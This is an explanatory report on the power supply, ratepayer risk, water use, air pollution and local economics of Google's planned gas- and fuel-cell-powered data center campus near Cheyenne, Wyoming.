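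The argument is stronger for fuel cells than for ordinary gas plants because the carbon in fuel cell exhaust is easier to capture and Bloom is selling the cells quickly to other data center builders. If AEP can show that capture works on two thousand cabinets, those customers could copy the design. Sridhar, Bloom's chief executive, predicted that big technology companies "will be the leaders in demonstrating carbon capture", according to Axios' *AI surge gives carbon capture a new push* (2026), though he has an interest in that outcome. Private buyers also matter more now because, according to Cleanview, the US Department of Energy has canceled $7.5 billion in funding for carbon management.

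Critics can reply that a promise of capture helps companies justify gas plants that will run with or without it. In Michigan, the utility DTE has proposed two new gas plants and claims that carbon capture will help it meet the state's climate goals, according to Canary Media's *A Michigan utility’s iffy plan to trap CO2*. Companies can also drop plans for clean power to meet demand. Net Power set out to build gas plants with no emissions but has given up that goal in order to supply data centers, according to Heatmap News' *Net Power Surrendered Its Clean Dreams to Data Center Demand* (2026).

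A project can also capture carbon dioxide from one source while most of a site's emissions continue. Illinois People's Action, a group critical of Broadwing, cited a report claiming that earlier capture at the Decatur industrial complex covered only 10 to 12 percent of the facility's total emissions. Cheyenne should capture a larger share, but emissions from other sources at the site would still continue.

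Both arguments have merit in Cheyenne, but one applies to the fuel cells and the other to the turbines. AEP committed to buying the fuel cells ten months before Google publicly promised to store most of their carbon dioxide, so capture there may well prevent emissions that would otherwise have happened. Other companies could also learn from the project, especially if AEP publishes its costs and year-round capture rates. The industry would learn nothing about carbon capture from the turbines unless Tallgrass's engineering study leads to a capture plant being built. Until then, Google's early purchase is a reason to support the fuel-cell project, but it can't justify the larger amount of gas that the campus would burn without capture.

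## Who pays for the power and who bears the risk

Tallgrass, AEP and Black Hills together plan to spend almost $13 billion on power plants for the campus. Google will own none of those plants, but it has promised to pay for all the electricity it uses and for the infrastructure its growth requires. The utility's rules should make Google pay its direct costs for as long as it remains a customer. If Google left early, other customers' protection would depend mostly on contract terms that have not been publicly reported.

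### What the promise covers

Google makes similar promises elsewhere. Measuredai quotes its general policy as structuring energy deals "to cover 100% of the costs of the power we use". For its planned data center in Pine Island, Minnesota, Google promised to "pay all costs associated with our electric service". There, Google and the utility Xcel designed a special charge through which Google pays for new wind, solar and batteries. Trellis' *How Google got ahead of the ‘bring your own’ data center power* (2026) describes the charge as modeled on one that the utility NV Energy is using in Nevada to fund a 115 MW geothermal plant.

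Google therefore has experience with contracts of this kind. But Xcel and NV Energy have far more customers than Cheyenne Light, so each of their customers would pay a smaller share of any cost the contracts didn't cover.

"Costs" can also be direct or indirect. A utility can charge one customer for direct costs such as fuel, power plants and a new substation, but nobody bills Google for an indirect cost such as a rise in the regional price of gas. Anisha Steephen, a former US Treasury adviser, told Trellis that without reform of electricity rates and grid connections, "the costs of the buildout land on household electricity bills". Google could keep its promise exactly as worded and still not fully address that concern.

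### Why Google buys from the utility

A data center that takes its power behind the meter buys from the utility only what it draws from the grid. It can start sooner because it doesn't have to wait for full grid service. But it may rely on the utility's lines for backup while paying little toward them, since utilities recover much of the cost of their lines through the power they sell.

Matt Field, Crusoe's chief real estate officer, told the county in January 2026 that the developers saw the Wyoming project as "bring your own power". But in its July filing with FERC, Tallgrass described an ordinary utility sale, in which Black Hills would buy the plants' entire output and resell it to Google at retail. The electricity would change owners at the substation on Tallgrass's land.

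The law probably explains much of this. Cheyenne Light has a franchised territory, as FERC (2020) noted in an order about an affiliated company. Other companies generally cannot sell electricity to end users inside such a territory, but Tallgrass can sell to the utility, which can then sell to Google.

Resale lets the Wyoming Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, supervise Google's service, and it makes Google contribute to the shared grid. It also makes Black Hills a middleman between Tallgrass and Google. If Black Hills promised Tallgrass 20 years of payments and Google stopped buying, Black Hills could still owe the money. Tallgrass's $7 billion investment, spread evenly over 20 years, comes to $350 million a year before fuel, interest and profit. A true behind-the-meter deal would have left that risk with Google and Tallgrass. Black Hills can protect itself by matching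 the two contracts, so that it owes Tallgrass only what Google owes Black Hills.

The fuel cells carry less risk for Black Hills, the utility, because AEP has its own 20-year agreement with Google. The electricity still passes through Black Hills, but an early exit would mainly be for AEP and Google to resolve.

The October contracts probably kept the resale design. Enerdata summarized them as agreements for Black Hills to supply the data center through 2048. In its August petition to the state commission, Google had said it would "purchase electricity from the Company and become a large-load customer". In October, Black Hills described its role as managing about 2.1 GW of contracted resources on a private microgrid, which also fits resale. That description would also fit an arrangement in which Black Hills operates the system for a fee and Google pays the plant owners directly. Such an arrangement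 would be safer for the utility's other customers, but a large change from what Tallgrass told FERC three months earlier.

### The tariff written for Microsoft

A tariff is a utility's published price list and terms of service, which the state commission must approve. Cheyenne Light's tariff for very large customers, called Large Power Contract Service, dates to 2011, when a prospective customer asked the utility for a proposal to serve a large data center. Cheyenne Light filed the tariff in October 2015. Microsoft joined the case and, as measuredai reports, told the commission that it could not carry out its plans in Cheyenne without the tariff.

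The commission approved the tariff in July 2016. It noted that the new load could nearly double the utility's existing load, and called the tariff "the beginning of a controlled experiment" under its continuing supervision. Google's 1.8 GW would be a much larger addition, about four times the utility's record peak of 439 MW, even though that record already includes ten years of data center growth. The peak rose by 40.7 percent in the three years to July 2026.

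Customers with a demand of 13 MW or more qualify for the tariff and form a separate class. The utility assigns each of them the costs it incurs to serve that customer. They don't pay for the plants that already serve Cheyenne's homes and shops, and they have no claim on those plants. Black Hills Energy's *Large Power Contract Service* (2024) requires each customer to have, or agree to obtain, its own "Eligible Capacity Resources", which can include generators that the utility builds and owns for that customer alone. A 2024 amendment added a requirement to keep backup generation on site.

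The rule that this capacity must equal at least 115 percent of peak load protects other customers against a shortage, because the data center should not have to compete with them for power during a heat wave or after a turbine breaks. The rule does not protect them against unpaid debts, because the percentage applies to the customer's actual monthly peak. If Google's load fell to zero, its capacity obligation would presumably fall to zero too, but the plants would still exist.

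The separation extends to the utility's planning. Cheyenne Light's 2026 resource plan forecasts that demand from large customers already under contract will peak at 650 MW by 2031–2033, but it includes no capacity for any of them. Google's campus does not appear in the plan.

Black Hills Energy's flyer for residents, *Powering the Future*, promises "No cost shifting". Wes Ashton, a vice president at the company, told Jean (2026), in *How Black Hills Energy Is Preparing For Surge*, that "the cost-causer is the cost-payer". The company serves about 12 data center sites for roughly eight customers, and it has asked for only one increase in base rates in the past decade. Base rates exclude fuel and purchased power, which customers pay for through separate adjustments to their bills. Ashton said data centers had helped to hold rates steady, but he had no figure for the effect.

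That record is evidence, but it comes from a much safer kind of business. *Demand and Distributed Energy Market Integration* (Schlachter, 2026) lists three ways Black Hills can supply a large customer: market energy, contracted resources and utility-owned resources. Microsoft and Meta get market energy, which Black Hills buys for them on the wholesale market in return for a management fee. If one of them left, Black Hills could mostly stop buying. In 2024 Black Hills Corp. called this a "capital-light service model".

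The $1.8 billion of new gas-fired generation that Pattanaik reported is capital-intensive, equal to 38 percent of Black Hills' $4.7 billion five-year capital plan, which did not include the Google project. If Black Hills owns the plants, as its plans suggest, Google would be the first customer for whom it had built generation under this tariff. Executives said on Black Hills Corp.'s *BKH Q4 2025 Earnings Call* that each type of supply had "its own distinct risks and considerations". As Jean points out, no large customer has yet scaled back or left, so the tariff has not been tested in the situation that matters most.

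### The proposed transmission charge

The cost of transmission lines is harder to assign to one customer than the cost of power plants, because everyone's electricity flows over the same network. On 19 June 2026 Cheyenne Light asked the commission for a new charge that would separate the costs more clearly. The charge would apply to customers on the large-load tariff and to others with dedicated transmission facilities of 25 MW or more.

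These customers would together pay 100 percent of the cost of new transmission built for them, and also a share of the existing network in proportion to their load. Three terms are meant to keep them paying:

- **Binding forecasts.** Each customer commits to a ten-year forecast of its demand, which it can raise but not lower.
- **Collateral.** The customer puts up security that the utility can claim if it doesn't pay.
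- **An exit fee.** A customer that leaves early pays toward the costs it leaves behind.

A case from the eastern United States shows why binding forecasts matter. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, planned to buy 6,800 MW of emergency capacity for data centers. It may now need as little as 630 MW because utilities cut their forecasts of large loads, according to Utility Dive's *How voters could shape electricity policy* (2026). If PJM had bought the full amount before those cuts, someone could have had to pay for thousands of unneeded megawatts.

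Cheyenne Light asked for a decision by 1 September, with the charge to start on 1 January 2027. When measuredai published its account in August, the commission had not ruled and the parties had not yet argued the merits. Microsoft had intervened as a customer whose own transmission costs were at stake, and Google had also intervened. Two industrial customers that had taken part in the dispute over the 2016 tariff, the explosives maker Dyno Nobel and Cheyenne Renewable Diesel, had brought in consultants. The state's consumer advocate was reviewing the proposal.

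Their interests are clearer than their arguments. Industrial customers would want to be sure they pay none of the data centers' costs. Microsoft would worry about having to cover Google's share. If the charge pools costs among all large customers and Google leaves without paying in full, Cheyenne's other data center companies, Microsoft and Meta, could have to pay the rest. Households would be protected in that case.

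Cheyenne Light already has a similar protection at the federal level. Since 2025, the formula for its wholesale transmission rates has excluded equipment assigned directly to a large retail customer, which totaled $78.8 million in the first year.

Google could benefit existing customers by paying a large share of the network costs they now pay alone. At full load, Google would account for about 80 percent of the combined peak if the utility counted all 1.8 GW. But most of that power will travel over dedicated lines outside the utility's transmission network. If the utility counted only the 590 MW of grid service, Google's share would be about 57 percent.

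In November 2025 the Wyoming Public Service Commission gave notice of a proposed transmission rate of $0.03575 per kilowatt-hour for Cheyenne Light's households, or about $29 a month for a home that uses 800 kilowatt-hours. If Google paid part of the transmission costs, household bills could fall, provided the network did not also have to grow. If Google then left, households would have to cover that part again.

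### Google's advances

Google began advancing money to Black Hills in April 2026 so that the utility could reserve generation equipment before the companies had a final contract. The balance was $201 million in early May and $285 million at the end of June. In July they raised the limit on the advances to $377 million.

Google also pays for the Robinson Substation, which costs about $20.5 million. Six of its ten line terminals are reserved for future use, so later customers may get some benefit from Google's spending.

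The advances are refundable. Black Hills recorded them as a debt and told investors that if the agreement expired without renewal, it would repay Google from its credit line, short-term loans and sales of new shares. The company would then have been left with the equipment. Turbines are scarce enough that it could probably have found a buyer, but its lenders and shareholders would have carried the risk in the meantime.

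The agreement was due to expire on 31 August, five weeks before Black Hills announced the final contracts. Presumably the two sides extended it, or the contracts replaced it. None of the tariff documents that measuredai examined explains how the utility should book, refund or convert a customer's payment for generation equipment. The risk moves from Google to Black Hills if Google gets its cash back once the utility owns the plants, but Black Hills has less to lose if Google's money stays in them.

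### If Google left after eight years

To illustrate how much could be at stake, suppose Black Hills spends $1.8 billion on plants for Google, and Google's payments cover that cost evenly over 20 years. Suppose also that service starts in 2028 and Google leaves in 2036. Cheyenne Light has a little over 43,000 electric customers, according to an undated notice from Black Hills Energy, which is close to the 42,700 in the 2020 FERC order.

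- $1.8 billion ÷ 20 years = $90 million a year
- $90 million × 8 years = $720 million paid
- $1.8 billion − $720 million = $1.08 billion left
- $1.08 billion ÷ 43,000 customers = about $25,100 each

Spread over the remaining 12 years, that would be about $174 a month, not counting the return a utility normally earns on its investments. At an assumed 7 percent, the return would add almost $150 a month in the first year. These figures assume an even split, which is crude because businesses use more power than homes and would pay more. Still, the bills would not be small however the $1.08 billion was divided among so few customers.

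Two of the assumptions matter a good deal and may not hold. Black Hills could sell the plants or use them for another data center, and Cheyenne Light has many prospective data center customers. Utilities also often pay off gas plants over more than 20 years. On a 35-year schedule, some of the cost would still be unpaid even if Google stayed until its contracts ended.

| What happens | Cost left unpaid | Per customer |
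|---|---|---|
| Google leaves after 8 years of a 20-year payoff | $1.08 billion | $25,100 |
| The same, but Black Hills sells the plants for 60% of what is left | $432 million | $10,000 |
| Google stays until 2048 on a 35-year payoff | $771 million | $17,900 |

The resale price in the second row may be too high. Google would be most likely to leave if demand for AI computing collapsed, and used turbines would then be cheap because other companies would be canceling data centers too.

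Black Hills could not automatically pass these costs on to households. It would have to ask the commission for permission to charge other customers, and the commission could refuse, leaving shareholders with the loss. The tariff's rule that each large customer pays the costs it causes would be a strong argument for refusing. But the commission also has to keep the utility able to borrow and operate, and a $1 billion loss at a company with 43,000 customers would put the commission under heavy pressure to agree.

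Good contract terms would keep the question from coming up. Synapse Energy Economics' *Best Practices for Large Load Tariffs* (2026), a guide for New Mexico's regulators, discusses terms that reduce the risk of "stranded costs", meaning investments that a utility has made but can no longer recover from the customer they were for. For this project, the most useful terms would be these:

- a minimum payment every year until 2048, whether or not Google uses the power
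- an exit fee at least equal to the unpaid cost of the plants, plus whatever Black Hills still owes Tallgrass
- a payoff schedule that ends no later than the contract does
- collateral, or a guarantee from Google's parent company, Alphabet

The guarantee matters because Google is building the campus through a subsidiary, Jupiter Star Holdings. If that subsidiary also signed the power contracts, only its own assets back its promise to pay, unless Alphabet guarantees it. Alphabet could easily afford the $1.08 billion, which is about two days of the $195–205 billion it expects to spend on capital projects in 2026. The greater risk is that Google's contract might not require it to pay.

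The exit fee, collateral and binding forecasts in Cheyenne Light's June proposal apply to the transmission charge, so they would not fill this gap. Protection against unpaid power plant costs has to come from Google's own contract. The commission is supposed to review the plan for serving each large customer, and Ashton told Jean that regulators check whether it protects existing ratepayers. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the contract's terms. Synapse Energy Economics notes that transparency affects whether other parties can judge how well existing customers are protected.

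Cheyenne Light has another tariff, for cryptocurrency miners, that assigns the risk more explicitly. Under Black Hills Energy's *Blockchain Interruptible Service* (2024), the company "assumes all financial and operational risks" and keeps any profit or loss out of other customers' rates. Similar wording in Google's case would make shareholders responsible for the $1.08 billion. Black Hills instead says the large-load tariff isolates risk to the large customer, but this protects other customers only while the large customer remains.

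The blockchain tariff also gives other customers a credit of $1 for every megawatt-hour the miners use. At a constant 1.8 GW, Google would use about 15.8 million megawatt-hours a year, so the same credit would be worth $15.8 million a year, or about $370 per customer. It would give Cheyenne's residents a direct financial benefit from the project and cost Google very little compared with the rest of its power bill.

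### The merger with NorthWestern

Black Hills, the company behind these contracts, agreed in August 2025 to merge with NorthWestern Energy, a utility in Montana and neighboring states. Montana's regulators gave final approval in a 3–2 vote on 10 November 2026. Ambarian (2026), in *Montana PSC approves NW Energy-Black Hills Energy merger in split vote*, described the approval as one of the last hurdles. MATR's *Montana’s Public Service Commission approved a $15.4 billion merger* (2026) puts the combined company at 2.1 million customers.

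Under the merger agreement, Black Hills Corporation takes the name Bright Horizon Energy Corporation when the deal closes. By 25 November Howland was calling Cheyenne Light a Bright Horizon utility, so the deal had probably closed by then. Cheyenne Light is still Google's utility.

A larger parent company can absorb a larger loss, which helps Cheyenne's customers if regulators decide that shareholders should pay for stranded plants. A larger parent doesn't spread the cost over 2.1 million households, because regulators set rates separately for each utility. According to the South Dakota Public Utilities Commission, the companies committed to keep filing for rates separately in that state and to have shareholders cover the costs of the merger. Regulators in other states would have every reason to block an attempt to charge their customers for Wyoming's costs.

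### What could still reach household bills

Even a perfect contract would leave some indirect costs, most obviously through higher gas prices. At a constant 1.8 GW, the campus would burn about 280,000 dekatherms a day, roughly a tenth of Wyoming's gas production but only about a quarter of one percent of the country's. Pipelines link Wyoming to the national market, so one campus should not move prices much. A rise of 10 cents per dekatherm would add $8 a year to the bill of a home that burns 80 dekatherms annually. Dozens of gas-powered campuses built at the same time could raise prices much more, and Google's contract with Black Hills would not prevent that.

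Black Hills would also pay more interest on loans for everything else if lenders came to see it as riskier because it had invested so much in one customer. An extra quarter of a percentage point on $1 billion of debt is $2.5 million a year, or about $2 for each of the 1.3 million customers that Black Hills had before the merger. This would become serious only if the company got into real trouble.

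Competition for equipment could raise other customers' bills. Data center developers are buying turbines as fast as manufacturers can build them, and a utility that needs a new plant for ordinary customers has to pay the same high prices. The large-load tariff keeps the cost of Google's own turbines off those customers' bills, but it doesn't protect them from higher prices for the turbines that serve them.

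Research on whether data centers raise household bills is mixed. In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that electricity prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew faster. Utilities there could spread the fixed costs of their grids over more sales. This supports Ashton's argument, but the finding covers a period when many grids had spare capacity and few individual customers needed a gigawatt.

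The evidence from PJM is more worrying, because data centers there have raised costs for people who live nowhere near them. PJM holds an auction that pays power plants for promising to be available, and customers across the region share the cost. In 2025 PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of one auction's cost, nearly two-thirds of the total, to existing and expected data centers. Cheyenne should avoid the most expensive version of this problem, because Cheyenne Light is outside PJM and doesn't buy capacity in such an auction, and Google has to supply its own capacity.

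Local prices so far reveal little about how data centers affect rates. In August 2026 Black Hills asked to raise rates in northeast Wyoming by 32 percent, about $32 a month for the average home, according to *Black Hills Energy wants to hike electric rates 32% in northeast Wyoming* (Bleizeffer, 2026). That area is outside Cheyenne Light's territory, so Google's campus is not a reason for the proposed increase. Cheyenne has had only one base-rate request in a decade, which is consistent with the company's claim that data centers help. But this one comparison can't separate the effect of data centers from other differences between the two areas, such as the age of the power plants or the timing of rate cases.

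Residents may also find it hard to check who is paying for what, because Google's supply will combine market energy, contracted plants and utility-owned plants, each with its own terms, plus a separate transmission charge if the commission approves it. In an interview for *Utilities should consider 'taking a breather' from rate cases* (Howland, 2026), Joseph Sullivan, vice chair of Minnesota's utility commission, raised concerns about overly complex ways of dividing data center costs and about declining public trust in institutions. A published exit fee and payoff schedule would build more trust in Cheyenne than another assurance that costs won't shift.

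## What the site will do to water and air

Air cooling should keep the data center's own water use very small. The gas plants beside it will probably use more, and Google's promise about cooling water does not cover them. Computer modeling for the turbine permit predicted that nitrogen dioxide would reach 99.7 percent of the federal limit.

### How air cooling works

In the closed cooling loop of a new AI data center, pumps push cool liquid through pipes to the chips, where it absorbs heat, and then to a heat exchanger, where it releases the heat before going around again. According to WyoFile, the liquid is usually a mix of water and propylene glycol, an antifreeze, and operators refill the loop only once every six years.

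Air cooling removes heat from the building with fans that blow outside air across coils full of hot liquid, as in a car's radiator. Refrigeration machines called chillers help on warm days. Cowboy State Daily's *Inside The $1.2 Billion Data Center Campus Being Built In Cheyenne* (2026) describes a similar system at Related Digital's campus, where air chillers and a closed loop keep the facility at 73 degrees.

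Evaporative cooling removes heat by turning water to vapor, so the operator has to keep adding more water. Cheyenne's mayor told Wyoming Public Media (2025) that Microsoft's first data center there used "a kind of swamp cooling system".

A closed loop can still use a lot of water if it passes its heat to an evaporative tower outside. Jonathan Brant, an environmental engineer at the University of Wyoming, said in Inside Climate News' *Wyoming County Approves Construction of What Could Become the Largest Data Center* that even a "quote-unquote closed loop" has losses, which he compared to the clouds above power plants' cooling towers. He is right about loops that end in a tower, but a loop that ends in dry coils loses only the water that leaks out or that crews drain for maintenance. Google's promise of air cooling is therefore stronger than the mayor's requirement of closed-loop cooling inside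 the city.

Air cooling saves water but uses more electricity. Google estimates that in many places a water-cooled data center uses about 10 percent less energy than an air-cooled one. On a 1.8 GW campus, 10 percent is 180 MW, or about 1.6 million MWh a year at constant load. Cheyenne's cool weather should reduce the difference, though its thin air carries away less heat, so the fans have to move more of it. Since most of the extra electricity will come from gas, air cooling will somewhat increase the site's greenhouse gas emissions and air pollution.

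### What evaporative cooling would have used

Removing one MWh of heat by evaporation takes about 390 gallons of water. Google's average water use is somewhat lower. The company expects its water projects to replenish 19 billion gallons a year by 2030, which it describes as more than double its 2024 consumption, so it used less than 9.5 billion gallons in 2024. Its data centers used about 31 million MWh of electricity that year, so the average was at most about 310 gallons per MWh across a fleet that includes some air-cooled sites.

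At a constant 1.8 GW, the campus would use 15.8 million MWh a year:

- 15.8 million MWh × 310 gallons = about 4.9 billion gallons
- 15.8 million MWh × 390 gallons = about 6.2 billion gallons

Actual use would be lower, since the load will vary and cold outside air could provide some of the cooling in winter. Even so, the campus could have used more water than the whole city. *Do Data Centers Guzzle As Much Water As People Fear?* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Cheyenne's water utility sold about 3.5 billion gallons in 2025, including 93 million to data centers.

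### What the companies promised and what the permits allow

In its site plan, Google commits to "no ongoing water demand for cooling operations" after the first fill. In January 2026, however, Crusoe had told the county that the first fill would take about as much water as 20 households use in a year, and that the system would then need less than three households' worth annually. At roughly 100,000 gallons per household per year, that is about 2 million gallons for the first fill and under 300,000 gallons a year afterward.

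Jean applied those figures to the whole facility, while measuredai applied them to each building. An early county filing put the total requirement at about 2 million gallons, which supports Jean's reading. If measuredai is right, Google's four buildings would need about 8 million gallons at first and up to 1.2 million a year.

The expected source of the water changed too. New Project Media, citing county filings, reported that the city's Board of Public Utilities would supply the 2 million gallons. By January, Tallgrass's project director was telling commissioners that the site would use deep wells and no public water.

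The companies made seven groundwater filings with the State Engineer's Office, which oversees water rights in Wyoming. According to measuredai, the filings total between 620 and 645 million gallons a year, depending on whether you add up the pumping rates or the annual volumes. Nearly all of that is for two wells. One is a permanent industrial well with a limit of 315 million gallons, and it is the only one whose stated uses include cooling. The other is for construction, and the right to use it expires at the end of 2030.

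| Water use or limit | Million gallons a year |
|---|---|
| Evaporative cooling at a constant 1.8 GW (estimate) | 4,900–6,200 |
| All water sold by Cheyenne's utility in 2025 | 3,500 |
| All seven groundwater filings | 620–645 |
| Permanent industrial well | 315 |
| Cheyenne's data centers in 2025 | 93 |
| Google's cooling after the first fill, using Crusoe's figures | Under 0.3, or 1.2 if they are per building |

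A permit limits how much a well's owner may pump. Companies tend to ask for more than they expect to use, because running short would be expensive and a larger permit would take time to get. Cheyenne's other data centers used less than their developers first proposed. Frank Strong, a manager at the city's water utility, told Jackson that the difference was significant and credited newer chips that can run at higher temperatures.

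The permanent well's limit is strong evidence that Google plans to use air cooling. Evaporating all 315 million gallons a year would remove only about 5 percent of the heat from a campus running at 1.8 GW. But the limit is also more than 250 times what Crusoe said cooling would need each year, even if Crusoe's figure was for each building. Either the applicants asked for a very large margin, or they expect to use the water for something else.

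### Water for the gas plants and construction

The most likely use of water is power generation. Jackson describes an analysis by the energy research firm Enverus that attributed about 90 percent of AI's water use to the power plants that supply the electricity. Unlike at most data centers, those plants are next door here, so any water they use will probably come from the same part of the county.

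A combined-cycle plant has to condense the steam that leaves its steam turbine. A plant that does this with evaporative towers typically uses about 200 gallons of water per MWh. At that rate, Tallgrass's two large units would need about 2 billion gallons a year at full output, more than six times the permanent well's limit. The plant must rely mostly on air to condense its steam, unless Tallgrass has another source of water.

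Cowboy State Daily's *Proposed Seminoe Power Plant Aims To Cut Water Use 95%* (2026) reports that the developer of another proposed Wyoming gas plant expects combined air and water cooling to cut water use by up to 95 percent. As a rough guide, the same saving in Cheyenne would leave water use at about 100 million gallons a year, which would fit within the permit but still be far more than the servers need. Many jet-derived turbines also inject water into the flame to reduce nitrogen oxides, so the smaller units could add to the total.

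Fuel cells use very little water. According to Oracle's *The facts about Project Jupiter water usage* (2026), the Bloom cells planned for a data center in New Mexico need a first fill of about 960,000 gallons, no water in normal operation and about 167,000 gallons a year for maintenance. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Oracle chose them over gas turbines after a newspaper said the project would need a million gallons a day. That is 365 million gallons a year, close to the limit on Google's permanent well. The saving in Cheyenne will be smaller because the fuel cells there will run alongside turbines.

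Carbon capture could make the fuel cells a source of water. Condensing the water vapor from their exhaust would yield roughly 400 million gallons a year if AEP captured 1.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Tallgrass might be able to treat that water and use it in the turbines, which would reduce pumping. Otherwise AEP would have to dispose of it. AEP has not published a capture design, so neither outcome is certain.

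Construction needs water for mixing concrete, compacting soil and keeping down dust. The construction well could supply about 300 million gallons a year, though the crews are unlikely to need that much every year. The well's water right expires a year before the county expects the campus to be finished, so the final year of work may need another source.

### The aquifers and the first well reports

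The permanent well must draw from either the deep Lance Formation or the Fox Hills, both of which lie below the Ogallala Aquifer that neighbors are worried about. The permit forbids opening the well to more than one formation, because that would let water move between them. This is a useful protection, but the drillers still have to properly seal the hole where it passes through the shallower layers.

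Groundwater levels in eastern Laramie County were falling long before the data center boom, and in 1981 the state created a special control area there in response. The deep formations, a separate concern, refill slowly, so heavy pumping draws mainly on stored water. The permitted 315 million gallons would irrigate about four ordinary center-pivot fields for a year, a modest amount for a farming county but a lot to take from a single well.

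Neither the companies nor their critics appear to have published measurements of water-level changes in the deep formations near the site. Randy Fox, who leads the neighboring homeowners' association, asked in January whether the state had enough data to allow deep drilling without harming the Ogallala. Brant also warned that pumping from an aquifer too salty to drink can affect a drinkable one if the two are connected, and that engineers need to study this first. Pumping tests and readings from nearby monitoring wells would provide much of the data Fox asked about.

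The first annual reports on the production wells are due on 15 February 2027. They can show only how much water construction is using, since service to the data center starts in 2028, so measuredai is too optimistic in expecting them to replace the argument over households and permit ceilings with real numbers. If the reports keep the same schedule, the first one to cover a working data center will arrive in early 2029, and the first to cover a whole year at full demand will arrive no sooner than early 2032.

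Google also promised in September to replenish the local watershed, as McCollum reported. Its general pledge is to replenish more water than it consumes at its own sites by 2030, which may not cover the water Tallgrass's turbines use. One of its replenishment projects helps Omaha's utility find leaking pipes, and another removes cedar trees in Oklahoma because they use a lot of water. Such projects can be useful without returning any water to the Lance or Fox Hills. Google's list of recent projects, last updated on 19 November, did not include one in Wyoming.

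Wastewater could be a problem even if the site uses little water. Jean (2026) reported in *Partner Pulling Out Doesn’t Slow Huge 2.7GW Cheyenne Project Jade Data Center* that the buildings would have their own treatment and septic systems. That should prevent a repeat of the contamination of Cheyenne's reuse system by Meta's contractor. Utility officials said that contamination had posed no threat to household drinking water, according to Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's office. But any failure of the on-site systems would happen closer to rural homes with their own wells. Brant's main worry is salt, which builds up as a plant reuses water and can make evaporation ponds hazardous. This concern applies more to the gas plants than to Google's sealed loops.

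### Fine particles and nitrogen dioxide

Fine particles (PM2.5) are less than 2.5 micrometers across and can travel deep into the lungs. Nitrogen dioxide irritates the airways. Much of it starts as nitric oxide, which forms when nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine in a hot flame.

Before Wyoming issued the turbine permit in July 2026, the site had to go through a federal review for large new sources of pollution. According to measuredai, the modeled level of fine particles was 96 percent of the annual standard, and nitrogen dioxide was 99.7 percent of the one-hour standard, or 0.3 parts per billion below the limit of 100. Regulators exclude roughly the seven worst days of each year and average the results over three years, so a single bad hour would not violate the one-hour standard.

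These percentages include more than the plant's own pollution. The nitrogen dioxide figure is cumulative, so it also counts other sources and the pollution already in the air. The Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation's *Source Impact Modeling Analysis*, for a gas treatment plant, shows how this kind of study works. The modelers combine that plant's emissions with several years of weather records, background levels and emissions from other facilities, then compare the highest results with the standards.

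Such studies usually assume that equipment emits as much as its permit allows, so actual levels should normally be lower. That is especially likely here because many of the turbines are backups. But the models are too imprecise for a margin of 0.3 percent to be reassuring. The EPA's modeling guidance has described errors of 10 to 40 percent in the highest estimates as typical. A result this close to the limit is enough for a permit, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the air will meet the standard. It also leaves very little room for another large source of nitrogen dioxide nearby, in a county where many more data centers are planned.

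The permit requires a network of air monitors within 180 days of startup, and the monitors must run for at least three years. If the first turbines start in early 2028, three full years of readings may not be available until late 2031. The highest pollution levels may occur in a small area that a badly placed monitor would miss.

The modeled percentages may already be out of date. Tallgrass asked in July to replace all the smaller turbines, and different engines and exhaust stacks could raise or lower the results. Residents can check both sets of figures on OpenAir, a website where the state posts permit applications and its analyses, according to the Wyoming Department of Environmental Quality's *Public Notices* (2025).

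### How the fuel cells compare

Fuel cells have no flame, so they produce very little nitrogen dioxide and few particles. Bloom rates its cells at about 0.002 pounds of nitrogen oxides per MWh. A new combined-cycle plant with good pollution controls emits roughly 0.05 pounds, about 25 times as much, and small simple-cycle turbines usually emit even more. At full output all year, AEP's 702 MW of cells would emit about 6 tons of nitrogen oxides, compared with roughly 250 tons from Tallgrass's two large units.

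Oracle (2026) also told New Mexico regulators that fuel cells would greatly reduce regulated emissions compared with the turbines and diesel generators it had first planned. Oracle wanted its permit approved, but the chemistry supports the claim. For people living near the Cheyenne site, this benefit is more certain than carbon capture because it requires no equipment beyond the fuel cells. However, turbines will supply most of the site's power, which limits both this benefit and the capture plan.

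Backup generators are another possible source of air pollution. Crusoe's plan included them on the campus, and it is unclear whether the batteries in Google's plan replace them. Backup generators need regular testing even if they rarely run in an emergency, and diesel models emit far more nitrogen oxides per MWh than modern gas turbines.

### Noise

Noise has received much less attention than water, although air cooling may make it worse. A campus that gives off 1.8 GW of heat through dry coils needs a great many fans running day and night, and the turbines next door will add to the noise. Ryan Luther of Enverus told Jackson that data centers are "not very loud compared to a power plant", but people near this campus will live near a power plant too.

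The homeowners' association wrote to the county before the January vote with concerns about noise, traffic, light and odors. "We accept the inevitability of the project," it wrote, and said it wanted to deal with problems before they started. Neither the county nor the companies appear to have published a noise study or a decibel limit for the site.

In *Our New Neighbor Is Very, Very Big* (Simpson, 2025), a local columnist describes how seven cryptocurrency-mining units at a smaller project in Cheyenne ended the quiet in his neighborhood. Noise-deadening walls went up after residents complained and the mayor got involved. Luther said almost all developers would be happy to build such walls, but they are easier to design before the fans and turbines are in place. Google and Tallgrass could measure the sound level at the nearest homes now, while the site is still quiet enough to give a fair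 baseline, and agree on a nighttime limit.

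## What the county gains in jobs, taxes and investment

Construction should bring thousands of jobs to Laramie County for several years, but the finished campus will probably employ only a few hundred people. Property tax is likely to be the largest lasting benefit, although Wyoming's school funding system will send much of it to the state. The $17 billion is a poor guide to local jobs or tax revenue because much of it will buy equipment made elsewhere.

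### What the $17 billion pays for

Google has not said what the sum covers. Reuters reported that Google would invest all of it, but the total may include some of the roughly $12.8 billion that Tallgrass, AEP and Black Hills plan to spend on power plants. These three companies are each buying their own generators, so their amounts probably don't overlap.

If that spending were part of the $17 billion, only about $4.2 billion would be left for Google's four buildings. At Cheyenne's other new campus, Related Digital is spending $1.2 billion on a first phase with 88 MW of computing capacity, or about $13.6 million per megawatt. At that price, $4.2 billion would buy roughly 310 MW, less than one of Google's buildings is likely to hold.

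The full $17 billion would buy about 1.25 GW. A campus with a load of 1.8 GW might use 1.5 GW for computing and the rest for cooling and other equipment, and very large buildings tend to cost less per megawatt. So $17 billion is close to the price of all four buildings with their electrical and cooling systems. Most likely, the money is Google's own and does not cover the power plants.

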